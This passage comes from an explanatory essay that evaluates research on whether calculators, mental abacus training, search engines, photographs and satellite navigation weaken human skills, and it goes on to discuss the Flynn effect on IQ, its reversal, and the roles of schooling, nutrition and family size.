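High-ability pupils may be an exception. Their average effect in computation was −0.31, based on ten results ranging from −1.33 to 0.54. On tests of basic skills as a whole, their average was −0.23, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.48 to 0.01. Graphing calculators also had a negative effect on computation when pupils worked without them. The average of −0.27 was statistically significant but came from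 only four results. At least two of these are also among the ten for high-ability pupils, so the two findings are not independent.

Ellington mentions the possible harm when discussing her results, but she concludes in her abstract that pupils' skills "will not be hindered by calculator use". Her figures support this conclusion for most pupils, but they aren't good enough to rule out a loss among the strongest. In her 2003 journal article, which covered 54 studies, she again found the clearest gains where pupils had calculators in both lessons and tests.

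### What the calculator trials could not show

Apart from the calculator, the two groups in these studies had equivalent lessons. Pupils with calculators still had a teacher who taught arithmetic, and they generally learned the same written methods as the other pupils. The averages therefore measure the effect of adding calculators to ordinary teaching, not the effect of dropping long division because calculators can do it, which is where substitution would do most damage. Across meta-analyses of classroom technology in mathematics, effects have usually been larger when the technology supplemented a teacher's lessons than when it replaced them.

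Ellington also found a few studies in which pupils used calculators together with special teaching materials. On problem-solving tests that allowed calculators, the average effect across seven results was 0.71, far above anything in the table. The comparison classes had neither the calculators nor the materials, so the effect can't be credited to calculators alone, and the materials may account for most of it.

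Young children, who have the most arithmetic still to learn, are nearly absent from her data. One study included kindergarten, one included grade 1 and none included grade 2, while nearly 70 per cent involved at least one of grades 8 to 12. Many of the trials were also short, with pupils in about four in ten using calculators for 30 days or less before the test. Seven studies only gave pupils a calculator for an exam. The researchers mostly compared existing classes rather than assigning pupils at random, so differences between teachers or classes could have affected the results. By then almost every American home had a calculator, so even the comparison pupils had probably used one.

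Evidence on whether the effects last is weaker still. Only three studies retested pupils after a planned delay, which ranged from two to twelve weeks. On delayed tests of basic skills without calculators, the average effect across four results was −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.11, which is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a small gain. On delayed tests with calculators, the average was 0.39, but the five results ranged from −0.40 to 1.32, too wide a spread for the average to be very informative.

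Ellington found only three results on transfer, meaning whether pupils could apply their skills in other areas of mathematics. All three came from tests taken with calculators, and she did not analyze them. None of the 53 studies she reviewed reported on estimation, the skill that lets a calculator user notice a mistake. Hembree had found a positive effect on estimation, but the effect was not statistically significant.

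The American teachers' council NCTM, which has encouraged calculators in classrooms since 1974, later reviewed nearly 200 studies of them. It concluded that teaching with calculators "does not contribute to any negative outcomes" for the development of skills and improves pupils' understanding of concepts. "Any" is too strong, given Ellington's figures for graphing calculators and high-ability pupils. A fairer reading is that most pupils who learn arithmetic in the usual way can also use a calculator without becoming worse at it. The studies didn't include people who had gone through school without learning to calculate on paper, or adults who had given it up twenty years earlier, so Krakauer's prediction could still be right about those groups.

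### How a mental abacus works

A Japanese abacus has a column of beads for each decimal place. Each column has one bead worth five above a bar and four beads worth one each below it. A bead counts only when the user pushes it against the bar. To show 38, the user pushes three lower beads to the bar in the tens column, and the upper bead and three lower beads in the units column, because 5 + 3 = 8.

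To add 47 to 38, the user starts with the tens column, which shows 3. Only one lower bead is left to add there, so the user adds 4 as 5 − 1, bringing down the upper bead and taking away one lower bead. This leaves 5 + 2 = 7. The units column shows 8, and adding 7 would be too much for one column, so the user adds 7 as 10 − 3, adding one bead to the tens and taking away three from the units. The tens column now shows 8 and the units column 5, so the answer is 85.

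Each step is a small movement that depends only on what the columns look like. Pupils practise these movements with real beads until they are automatic. Then the teacher takes the abacus away and the pupils do the same sums by picturing it, often still moving their fingers in the air.

Visual working memory, which holds images for a few seconds while a person uses them, has room for only about three or four items, but picturing 888 on an abacus takes twelve beads. Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied how trained children in India manage this. They concluded that the children store the abacus as a series of columns, each of which counts as a single item with its own arrangement of beads, so 888 takes up three places in memory instead of twelve.

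The children's mistakes support this account. According to Discover's *A Mental Abacus Lets Math Whizzes Bypass Language*, there was no clear limit to how many numbers they could add in a row, but their performance dropped sharply when the numbers had more than three digits. Each extra digit needs another column on the imagined abacus, while a longer list only takes more steps. Frank and Barner also gave people a verbal task to do while they calculated. It disrupted trained children much less than people who had never learned the technique, which suggests that the children were not adding by talking to themselves.

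On this account, the technique needs only ordinary visual memory, because the abacus happens to arrange numbers in a form that suits it. Pupils who learn the technique would then get better at arithmetic but not at remembering or picturing things in general.

### Three years of abacus lessons in India

Children who excel at mental abacus may have been good at arithmetic to begin with, or unusually keen. To rule this out, Barner, Alvarez and colleagues ran a randomised trial, reported in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuo-Spatial Format* (2016), with 204 children in the Indian state of Gujarat, aged five to seven at the start. For three years, one group had three hours of abacus training a week, while the other spent the same time on extra lessons from the standard mathematics curriculum.

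Without the comparison group's extra lessons, any benefit could have come from the abacus group spending more time on numbers. After three years, the abacus group did better on arithmetic, including on a standardised test. Because the children worked without a physical abacus, this is an effect *of* the tool. Random assignment makes this result much more convincing than the comparisons between readers and non-readers.

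Barner and colleagues also found no sign that the training had changed basic abilities such as working memory. Children who started with better spatial working memory, the ability to keep locations and arrangements in mind, gained more from the abacus lessons. In comments published in The Psychologist, the researchers said the technique is likely to help "some children" with calculation by building on abilities they already have. This is what Frank and Barner's account would predict.

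The benefit takes a long time to appear, if it appears at all. Another trial randomly assigned whole classes of first- and second-graders to one year of mental abacus instruction. The first-graders struggled to master the abacus. The second-graders found it easier and showed some signs of a better grasp of place value, such as that the 3 in 38 stands for thirty. But neither age group did significantly better than its comparison group at computation or on tests of cognitive abilities. The children in Gujarat trained for three years, probably more than 300 hours in all. Quick addition of three-digit numbers may not be worth that much practice for someone who always has a phone within reach.

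### Whether the benefits go beyond arithmetic

Abacus training doesn't improve performance on some tasks that look very similar to abacus arithmetic. *Abacus Training Modulates the Neural Correlates of Exact and Approximate Calculations* (2013) tested Chinese children on addition problems that called for either an exact or an approximate answer. Children with abacus training were more accurate than untrained children only on the exact problems. An abacus gives exact totals, so perhaps its users get little practice at judging roughly how large an answer should be. If so, even a tool that trains its user can fail to teach the kind of estimation that a calculator user needs.

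The evidence is more promising for remembering digits. *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children* (2025) compared schoolchildren who had four months of abacus training with others who had none. The trained group improved much more at repeating strings of digits forwards and backwards. The training may have enlarged their memory, or they may have set the digits on an imagined abacus and read them off. In the second case, abacus arithmetic and digit recall share what Thorndike and Woodworth called an identical element, and the improvement is near transfer.

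The same children also took an abstract reasoning test in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern. Scores rose significantly in both groups, so the trained group's gain is not evidence of far transfer. By the second sitting, all the children were four months older and had seen the test before.

Several studies of longer training do report better working memory. The 2021 review *Cognitive training using the abacus* covers six studies of children, five of which found improvements in arithmetic. In one of the six, researchers followed 51 participants over five years and concluded that the training had improved working memory. Two others, one with 70 children trained for three years and one with 112 participants trained for five, reported an association between abacus training and visuospatial working memory, which holds images and locations.

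These results conflict with the Indian trial. Training lasted longer in two of the studies, so three years at three hours a week may not have been enough. The associations could also have arisen because children with good visual memories take to the abacus and stay with it. In Gujarat, the children with better spatial memory benefited most. The Indian trial deserves more weight than the associations because it was randomised, although one trial can't rule out a small improvement in memory.

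*Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* (2016), a review, argues that abacus training has broader benefits. It cites studies that found transfer to memory and general intelligence, and describes one study of children with mild intellectual disabilities as further evidence that abacus skills contribute to general cognition. In that study, the children who had abacus training did better than a comparison group at computation, understanding mathematical concepts and applying mathematics to everyday situations. All three are mathematical skills, so the study is evidence that abacus training can help with mathematics, but not that it improves other kinds of reasoning.

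## Search engines and other external memory

People who practise long enough on an abacus can calculate without it, but most people who look up a fact don't plan to stop relying on the search engine. This again raises the narrower version of Thamus's worry, that people remember less about a particular thing when they know they can look it up. Psychologists have tested this mostly with trivia and lists of words, and sometimes with real searches, photographs and navigation devices.

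### Remembering who knows

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner described how couples and colleagues divide the work of remembering. A man may not know a friend's birthday but know that his wife does. Wegner called this transactive memory. Each partner remembers some facts and has a rough idea of what the other knows, so together they can answer more questions than either could alone. The arrangement works as long as they can reach each other and remember who knows what.

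In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner proposed in the journal *Science* that the Internet had become a partner of this kind. If so, people who don't know an answer should immediately think of computers. They should also remember less of the information they expect a computer to store, and more about where to find it. Four experiments tested these predictions and made the "Google effect" famous, although no participants searched the Internet. *The Psychologist* commented that writing the facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect.

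### Whether hard questions bring computers to mind

In the first experiment, Harvard students answered a set of easy yes-or-no trivia questions and a set of hard ones. After each set, they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to identify the colour. A word that is on someone's mind draws attention to its meaning, which slows the response. After the hard questions, the students took an average of 712 milliseconds to respond to computer-related words and 591 to other words. After the easy questions, the gap was smaller, at 603 milliseconds against 559.

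In 2018, Camerer and colleagues tried to replicate 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, including this one. They tested 104 people and then another 130. The *p*-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, was 0.26 in the first round and 0.45 for both rounds together, according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Statistical significance usually requires a value below 0.05.

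The replicators had asked Sparrow's team for materials and received none. Sparrow replied after publication that their version differed from hers. They had shown each word twice in a block, whereas her students saw it once. Her students also had to memorise a new six-digit number before every word, while the replicators set one number per block. She had run the original in 2006, so its computer words were out of date.

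Hesselmann (2020) then tried to meet these objections in a German study, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, by using up-to-date words such as "WhatsApp", showing each one once and setting a new number before every word. After hard questions, the 89 people in the main analysis took 821 milliseconds on computer words and 825 on other words. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. Yet 73 per cent of those who answered a question about their habits said they would normally look up a hard trivia question online. People may well think of the Internet when they are stuck, but this task doesn't detect it.

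Hesselmann also found problems in the original paper. Its supplement gives the sample as 46 students, but the statistics fit 69 better, and Sparrow's team has confirmed both figures at different times. One of the main results came from only four brand names (Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike). Each student's time for each name came from a single key press, so a few slow presses could have produced the result.

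Both replications tested only this first experiment. The claim that people remember less of what a computer will save comes from the paper's other experiments. News coverage has sometimes treated the replications as tests of the whole Google effect. For example, KQED, an American public broadcaster, described the 2018 result together with failed memory experiments.

### Memory for what the computer will keep

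In the second experiment, students read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. The researchers told some students in each half to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could.

Students who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled 31 per cent of them, or 29 per cent if they had been trying to remember. Those who expected it to save them recalled 22 and 19 per cent respectively. The difference is about four statements out of 40. The reported statistics imply 60 students, or about 15 in each of the four groups.

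In the third experiment, each of 28 people was told that the computer had erased some statements, saved others and put the rest in a folder with a name such as "Facts" or "Items". When asked later whether a statement was exactly the one they had read, people were right 93 per cent of the time for erased statements and 85 to 88 per cent for saved ones. For statements saved in a named folder, they picked the right folder only 23 per cent of the time.

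This changed in the fourth experiment, in which 32 people recalled 49 per cent of the folders and only 23 per cent of the statements. But the comparison was unfair, because people got a cue for each folder, such as "What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?", and had to recall the statements on a blank page. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledged this and relied instead on an analysis that paired each statement with its folder. On average, people remembered both the statement and its folder 17 per cent of the time, only the statement 11 per cent, only the folder 30 per cent and neither 38 per cent. They took the 30 per cent as a sign that people remember where to find information they have forgotten.

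By the same figures, people knew the folder for roughly 60 per cent of the statements they recalled (17 out of 28) and 44 per cent of those they had forgotten (30 out of 68). If remembering the folder made up for forgetting the statement, the second percentage should be higher than the first. It seems more likely that some statements made a stronger impression, so people remembered both the statement and its folder.

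Later memory experiments have had mixed results. KQED reports that researchers at a 2018 psychology conference described repeated failures to find that people remember deleted information better than saved information. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found this effect when a practice session had shown participants that the computer kept what they saved, but not when the session had shown that saving was unreliable. In a second experiment, again with reliable saving, they found the effect across ten trivia topics. A much smaller study, Nagam's *Internet use, users, and cognition* (2023), also found lower recall of information that its 20 participants expected to be able to look up.

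In *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, the McGill Office for Science and Society asks why a practice session should be necessary when the 2011 study had none. The study's third experiment did have one, in which participants could open the folders, although the paper describes none for the second. The theory also predicts that the effect depends on reliable storage, since people wouldn't count on a forgetful partner to remember a birthday. The effect is probably real when people can rely on the storage, but the evidence comes from a handful of small experiments with facts that participants had no reason to care about.

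Taking photographs seems to have a larger effect. Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025), in *The cost of saving*, showed students 45 artworks and told them the study was about how people experience art. Twenty minutes later, the students had to pick out each work from two similar ones. They were right 78 per cent of the time for works they had only looked at and 63 per cent for those they had photographed with their own phones. Using a clumsier tablet lowered scores no more than using a phone, so the distraction of handling a camera is probably not the main reason. In a second study, taking screenshots required less effort than taking photographs but reduced the score further, to 54 per cent.

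Trust in the device to remember the art may not explain the students' loss, because earlier experiments by Soares and Storm found the same loss when people deleted each photograph immediately. Perhaps taking a picture makes people feel that they have already taken something in, or years of saving pictures have made them habitually stop paying attention when they take one.

### What people gain by saving

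Forgetting one thing can make it easier to learn another. In 2015, Storm and Stone had people study two lists of words, A and then B. Before moving on to B, participants either saved A on a computer, knowing that they could study it again, or deleted it. Participants remembered more of B when they had saved A. Psychologists call this saving-enhanced memory. The usual explanation is that having to hold on to the words in A interferes with remembering the words in B.

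Two other results support this explanation. The benefit did not appear when list A was too short to interfere much. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* also describes an experiment with 48 students in which the benefit disappeared when the students thought the saved file might not be there later.

The effect also occurs with paper. In *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, Flusberg and Ramos (2018) gave 50 students printed lists of ten words to put in a folder or feed into a shredder. On average, they remembered 3.9 words from the second list after saving the first and 3.3 after shredding it, an effect size of 0.47. The original experiments found effects of 0.72 to 0.93, with only 20 to 24 people in each key condition. Students who took notes by hand and those who typed them benefited about equally, though the sample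 was too small to detect modest differences.

People also seem to choose sensibly what to save. In four experiments reported in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), participants had to learn word pairs and could save some of them on a computer. They saved the hardest pairs.

Screenshots don't bring the same benefits. In *Digital amnesia*, Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026) ran seven experiments with 892 students to test whether taking a screenshot, which weakens memory for what was captured, helps people in other ways. Students who took screenshots were no better at remembering the source of an image, solving arithmetic problems afterwards or recognising the next set of pictures. They recalled slightly more of a second set of artworks, but only in one version of the experiment and with very lenient marking. Unlike Storm and Stone's participants, most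 of these students weren't trying to memorise anything, so taking a screenshot may not have freed any effort for other tasks.

Saved material almost certainly helps people remember while they have it at hand. In *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, Burnett and Richmond (2025) combined experiments in which people did memory tasks with or without an external aid. The benefit was larger when people had to use the aid than when they could choose, which may mean that people given the choice use aids less than would help them. Offloading also narrowed the differences between people's scores. This could be because people with poor memories gained most, or because nearly everyone with an aid scored close to the maximum.

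These are effects *with* a tool, and people can remember less without it. In one experiment in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, participants copied a pattern from a model. Those who could look back at the model freely did so more often and finished in 49 seconds on average, against 55 for people whose access was restricted. They scored slightly lower on a later memory test, 10.6 against 10.9. The loss is greater when people unexpectedly lose notes they were counting on. According to the review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, they do worse than people who relied on memory from the start.

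### Searching for an answer and being given one

Typing trivia into a folder is not much like using a search engine. The five experiments in *Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021) came closer. Participants studied for a quiz on subjects such as treatments for autism. Some had to find a particular web page online and read it, while others were given the same text directly. The searchers pasted the page's address into a box to prove they had found the right one.

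People who searched for the page did worse on the quiz than people who were given it, although they were at least as confident that they had learned the material. Following a link to the page did less harm than searching for it, so reading online was not the problem. Fisher and colleagues argue that searching reminds people how easily they could find the information again. Another possibility is that typing queries and checking results used up attention that the other group gave to the text. The experiments compared searching with being given the right page. Outside a classroom, people are rarely given the right page, and they may never see it if they don't search.

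The order in which people think and search matters too. KQED describes a 2021 study in which participants who tried a programming problem before searching Google did better afterwards than those who could search right away. The advantage was larger for people who had some programming experience. In a follow-up by the same researchers, four out of five people preferred to search first.

### What the pooled studies measure

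*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 35 comparisons from 22 articles, involving 30,889 people aged 12 to 89. It reports a moderate overall effect. But the individual effect sizes range from −0.85 to 4.38, and the average is a poor measure of how much people remember because the studies measured different things, including mental effort, brain activity and people's opinion of their own intelligence.

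Much of this evidence is also correlational, so it can't separate cause from effect. The comparisons average nearly 900 people each, while none of the four experiments of 2011 had more than 69, so surveys probably account for most of the participants. Gong and Yang discuss, for example, a study of problematic Internet use among teenagers and one relating older people's Internet use to their mental functioning.

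Their conclusion that North Americans are more susceptible is also doubtful. It rests on a negative coefficient, but positive numbers on their scale mean a stronger Google effect, so a negative coefficient would normally mean a weaker one.

### Satellite navigation

People practise finding their way for years, so a tool that does it for them could weaken that skill as well as leave a few facts unlearned. Several studies have found that people who follow a route with satellite navigation learn less about it than people who use a map or no aid. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for a more lasting effect. They estimated the lifetime hours that 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, had spent using satellite navigation, and tested them without it in two virtual mazes.

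One maze had twelve paths leading out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance as landmarks. The paths came in pairs, and drivers had to learn which path in each pair led to a hidden object. They could memorise a response, such as "turn left at the pyramids", or work out where the object lay in relation to the landmarks. The researchers then paired the paths differently, which caused errors for people who had memorised responses, because the right path might now be on the other side. For the second maze, drivers later drew a map and described how they had found their way.

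Drivers who had used satellite navigation for more hours did slightly worse on the first test with the new pairs, drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so hours of use accounted for only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation between drivers. Hours of use was not significantly related to how quickly people learned either maze.

Dahmani and Bohbot think it unlikely that poor navigators simply use GPS more, because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction any lower. But in their data these ratings were a poor measure of ability. Drivers who thought they had a good sense of direction learned the first maze faster but did worse when the pairs changed, and in the second maze the ratings did not predict performance. Drivers who felt dependent on GPS did rate themselves as poor navigators. *How is GPS used?* (2024) cites several other studies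 that link greater dependence to a poorer sense of direction, more anxiety about finding the way and less ability to learn the layout of new places.

Following people over time would help to show which came first, but only 13 of the 50 drivers were retested about three years later. The researchers hadn't planned a follow-up, and many of the drivers had moved away. Among the 13, those who had used satellite navigation more between sessions declined more on the second test with changed pairs, with a correlation of −0.68 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.91 to −0.10). On the first test with changed pairs, the correlation was 0.05. Heavier users also declined more at map drawing. With so few people, one or two unusual drivers could account for much of this. A better study would pay some drivers to switch the device off for a year and test everyone before and after.

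### Lost capacity or a choice of what to store

In the third of the 2011 experiments, the same people remembered erased statements better than saved ones within a single session. Their capacity to remember can't have changed from one statement to the next, so they must have used it differently, much as students remember less of a text when they know it won't be in the exam. The gains from saving a word list support the same explanation, because people could use the memory they spared on one list for another.

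However, this offloading is not entirely deliberate. Telling people to remember the trivia didn't improve their recall, and taking photographs weakened memory even when people deleted them at once. Such habits could persist without the device, which would make them an effect *of* the tool even if people lost no capacity to remember.

A 2009 randomised trial by Slegers and colleagues tested capacity more directly. Gong and Yang report that teaching healthy older people to use the Internet for the first time had no detectable effect on their cognitive abilities. Older beginners may respond differently from people who have had a search engine since childhood. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Cash and colleagues argue that skills decay without practice but that basic capacities such as working memory are hard to change in either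 direction. The abacus trial in Gujarat fits this view, since three years of training left working memory much as it was. If the view is right, drivers who stop finding their own way could lose some skill at navigation while their general memory stays as good as before.

Choosing not to memorize things can still make later learning harder, because new facts are easier to remember when they connect with old ones. Someone who looks up every fact about a subject and retains none of them will find the next article on it harder to follow, even if their memory is good.

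## The Flynn effect: how a whole population's test performance changed

Studies of calculators, search engines and navigation devices rarely follow people for more than a few years, but psychologists have used intelligence tests since the early twentieth century. In that time, people spent more years at school, acquired many new devices and scored higher on the tests. This rise in scores is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the New Zealand political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. Test-takers normally work without a calculator or anywhere to look up answers, so their scores show what they can do unaided. The causes of the rise are hard to identify because food, families, work and schools all changed in the same decades as the tools.

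### How a rise in IQ comes to light

An IQ score compares a person with other people. The publisher of a new test gives it to a large, representative sample of the population, then sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. Suppose the sample averages 40 right answers out of 60, with a standard deviation of 8. Anyone who later gets 48 right is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115.

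Every new test is scored so that the average is 100, so a rise shows up only when people take an old test. If a new sample 25 years later averages 44 on the same 60 questions, its average IQ by the old standard is 107.5. The publisher then re-norms the test so that 44 right answers earn a score of 100. Someone who gets 44 right before and after the change loses 7.5 points without having got any worse. The loss can matter because in some countries an IQ score can affect whether a child gets special education, or even whether a court can impose a death sentence, as Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) point out in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*.

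According to the magazine *Reason*, Flynn reported in 1984 that American IQ scores had risen 14 points between 1932 and 1978, about 3 points a decade. Flynn recalls in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that in November of that year a Dutch researcher sent him data showing enormous gains among Dutch men in a single generation. By 1987 he had found gains of 9 to 20 points per generation in one nation after another (Flynn and Dickens, 2001, *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*). He reasoned that either children were far brighter than their parents or IQ tests were sometimes a poor measure of intelligence.

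### The size of the rise

Pietschnig and Voracek combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Full-scale IQ, an average across different kinds of test, rose by 0.28 points a year. Scores rose fastest, by 0.41 points a year, on tests of fluid intelligence, which require reasoning but little knowledge, such as continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8. They rose by 0.30 points a year on spatial tests, such as recognising a rotated cube, and by 0.21 on tests of crystallized intelligence, which measure vocabulary and factual knowledge.

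Between 1909 and 2013, full-scale IQ rose by about 30 points, or two standard deviations. By 2013 norms, an average person of 1909 would have an IQ of about 70, lower than roughly 98 per cent of the 2013 population. Most people in 1909 probably did not have that much trouble thinking, so researchers argue about what the scores mean as well as what raised them.

The rise was also uneven. Full-scale scores climbed by about 7 points per decade in the 1920s and early 1930s, 2 per decade between 1935 and 1947, 3 per decade until the mid-1970s, and a little over 2 per decade after that. Gains on crystallized tests had nearly stopped by the late 1980s.

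### Where scores have stalled or fallen

Norway has unusually good data on the reversal because its armed forces tested nearly all young men for compulsory service. The average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell. One explanation for such declines is that less able parents have more children, so each generation inherits slightly less ability. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) by comparing brothers. Younger brothers do not inherit worse genes than older ones, so if this explanation is right, the decline should appear between families but not between older and younger brothers.

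Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall in scores between brothers. In their first analysis, the fall between brothers was much smaller than the fall between families. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) explains that the two matched only after several adjustments. One adjustment was for men with missing scores, who had become more common and tended to have low-scoring brothers. The claim that the fall between brothers accounts for the entire decline depends on those adjustments, but any decline between brothers needs an environmental cause. The data also showed that less able men had fewer children than more able men.

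Other Nordic countries show similar patterns. Danish conscripts' scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, stagnated in the 1990s and then fell, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026). Finnish scores rose until 1997 and then declined. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites evidence that scores have fallen in 13 countries on four continents.

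In the United States, Dworak and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of nearly 400,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on number series and on matrix problems, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern, but rose on mental rotation of three-dimensional shapes. The participants were volunteers, so part of the change could be due to differences in who visited the website over time. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) notes Dworak and colleagues' caution that a generation with higher scores is not necessarily smarter in practice.

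*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) avoided the volunteer problem by using representative samples of 15-year-olds, 19,474 in all. Scores for completing sequences of geometric figures fell by about 5 IQ points between 2012 and 2022. Most of the fall came between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer. The researchers checked whether particular questions had become harder relative to the others and found no sign of it. But if the move to computer made every question slightly harder by the same amount, that check would miss it, and the result would look like a loss of ability.

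Austrian results show that scores can still rise. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) reports gains in all six abilities tested between 2005 and 2018, with the largest in numerical reasoning. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) found gains on all twelve subtests between 1992 and 2007 among Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers. Only three subtests had data up to 2016. Between 1992 and 2016, scores rose by 0.32 points a year on one of these, verbal fluency, and fell by 0.30 points a year on another, verbal analogies. The exact rates are uncertain because that comparison included only about 200 people.

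### Food, family size and practice with tests

Better nutrition fits several features of the rise. Both young children and adults gained, and the gains slowed around the Second World War. People also gained most on fluid tests, which malnutrition seems to affect more than tests of knowledge. If nutrition caused the gains, they would also shrink once nearly everyone had enough to eat. But Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains in adults than in children on fluid and spatial tests, so something after early childhood must have added to the gains.

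Height, which also depends on nutrition, has not followed IQ closely. Dickens (2009), in *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn*, notes that Americans stopped growing taller in about 1952 while their IQ scores kept rising. In Norway, height increased mainly among taller people, while IQ increased mainly among low scorers.

Less disease would help in much the same way as better food, because children fighting infections have less energy for brain development. Lead poisoning also harms the brain, and researchers have credited restrictions on lead paint and petrol with 4 to 5 points of the American gain since the 1970s. Lead can't explain the earlier rise, because exposure was increasing then.

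Smaller families might also have raised scores, because each child gets more of the parents' attention and later-born children tend to score a little lower than their older siblings. Researchers in Norway concluded that part of the rise there came from a decline in large families, according to *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality*. Contrary to this explanation, Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores since 1960 had risen faster in countries with higher birth rates, though a national birth rate is a crude guide to the size of the families in a sample. The comparison of brothers is stronger evidence because brothers grow up in the same family. A steady rise from older to younger brothers, after allowing for birth order, cannot come from families getting smaller, so family size can explain little of the rise among Norwegians born between 1962 and 1975.

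People may also have become better at taking tests. Someone who guesses on every hard multiple-choice question will outscore an equally able person who leaves those questions blank. Studies in Estonia and German-speaking countries have found that guessing contributed to the gains, but substantial gains remained after the researchers allowed for it. Guessing also helps little on tests that ask people to supply a definition or fact, and scores were rising before multiple-choice matrix tests appeared in the 1930s.

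Pietschnig and Voracek favour a broader theory. They suggest that people have fewer children, have them later and can invest more in developing specific abilities where food is reliable and disease is rare. The theory includes nutrition, health, family size and schooling, and allows causes to differ between countries, so it is compatible with nearly any pattern of results. But it fits badly with their own finding that gains were larger where birth rates were higher.

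### What a year of school adds

Intelligent children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison of people with more and less schooling exaggerates the effect of schooling on intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, using only studies designed to reduce this problem. The table shows their estimates of the effect of one additional year of school.

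| Comparison | Average age at the test | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| People with different amounts of schooling, allowing for their scores in childhood or adolescence | 63 | 1.2 |
| People before and after a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 |

The 5.2-point gain is the least informative about lasting gains, because the children were still at school and many of their tests covered reading, arithmetic and other taught material. On the remaining tests, the gain was 3.8 points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed the two groups into adulthood to see whether the difference persisted.

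Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and its municipalities made the change at different times. In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (2012), Brinch and Galloway used these differences in timing to study men born between 1950 and 1958, whom the army tested at about 19. They compared the change in scores in municipalities that had just adopted the reform with the change over the same period in those that had not. The average rose by 0.6 points, according to HealthDay's *More Schooling Might Raise IQ*, and Brinch and Galloway estimated that an extra year of school raised scores by 3.7 points.

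Both numbers can be right because the reform changed little for boys who would have stayed in school anyway. It lengthened the average boy's schooling by about 0.16 years (0.6 divided by 3.7), or roughly two months. The estimate of 3.7 points assumes that the reform raised scores only by adding time at school. But the reform also introduced a standard academic curriculum, and if better lessons raised scores too, an extra year alone would raise them by less than 3.7 points. The estimate of 0.6 points does not depend on this assumption. Norwegian scores rose by about 1.6 points across these nine birth years, so the reform could account for at most a little over a third of that rise.

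The gains from school seem to last. In the studies of changes in the law, the benefit was no smaller at 71 than at 18. In the studies that adjusted for earlier scores, the estimated benefit was 2.2 points at age 18 and still 0.5 at 83. The estimates at different ages come from different groups of people, so they do not directly show how the benefit changes as a person ages. The benefits of preschool programmes, by contrast, tend to fade by early adulthood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that more schooling may lead people into complex jobs that keep them in practice.

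If average schooling in a country rose by six years and each year added 2 IQ points, schooling would account for 12 of the 30 points gained in a century. But nobody has tested rigorously whether the benefits add up like this, and the ninth year of school may raise IQ less than the third year does.

Pietschnig and Voracek doubt that schooling explains the large gains on fluid tests, since school mostly teaches knowledge. The studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined weaken this objection. Where changes in the law had lengthened schooling, an extra year of school added 2.3 points on fluid tests and 1.0 on crystallized ones, although the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory as well as knowledge and reasoning.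 Three years of abacus lessons in Gujarat had not produced such broad gains, perhaps because schoolwork is more varied than bead arithmetic, or because both groups in Gujarat were already at school.

### Flynn's view: new habits of thought

Flynn came to believe that people had learned to look at the world in a more scientific way. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, an American in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. The first answer shows knowledge of both animals, but it reflects an interest in what they are useful for, while the test rewards sorting them into abstract classes. Flynn thought people had also become more willing to reason from hypothetical premises, which Luria's villagers were reluctant to do when he asked them about white bears.

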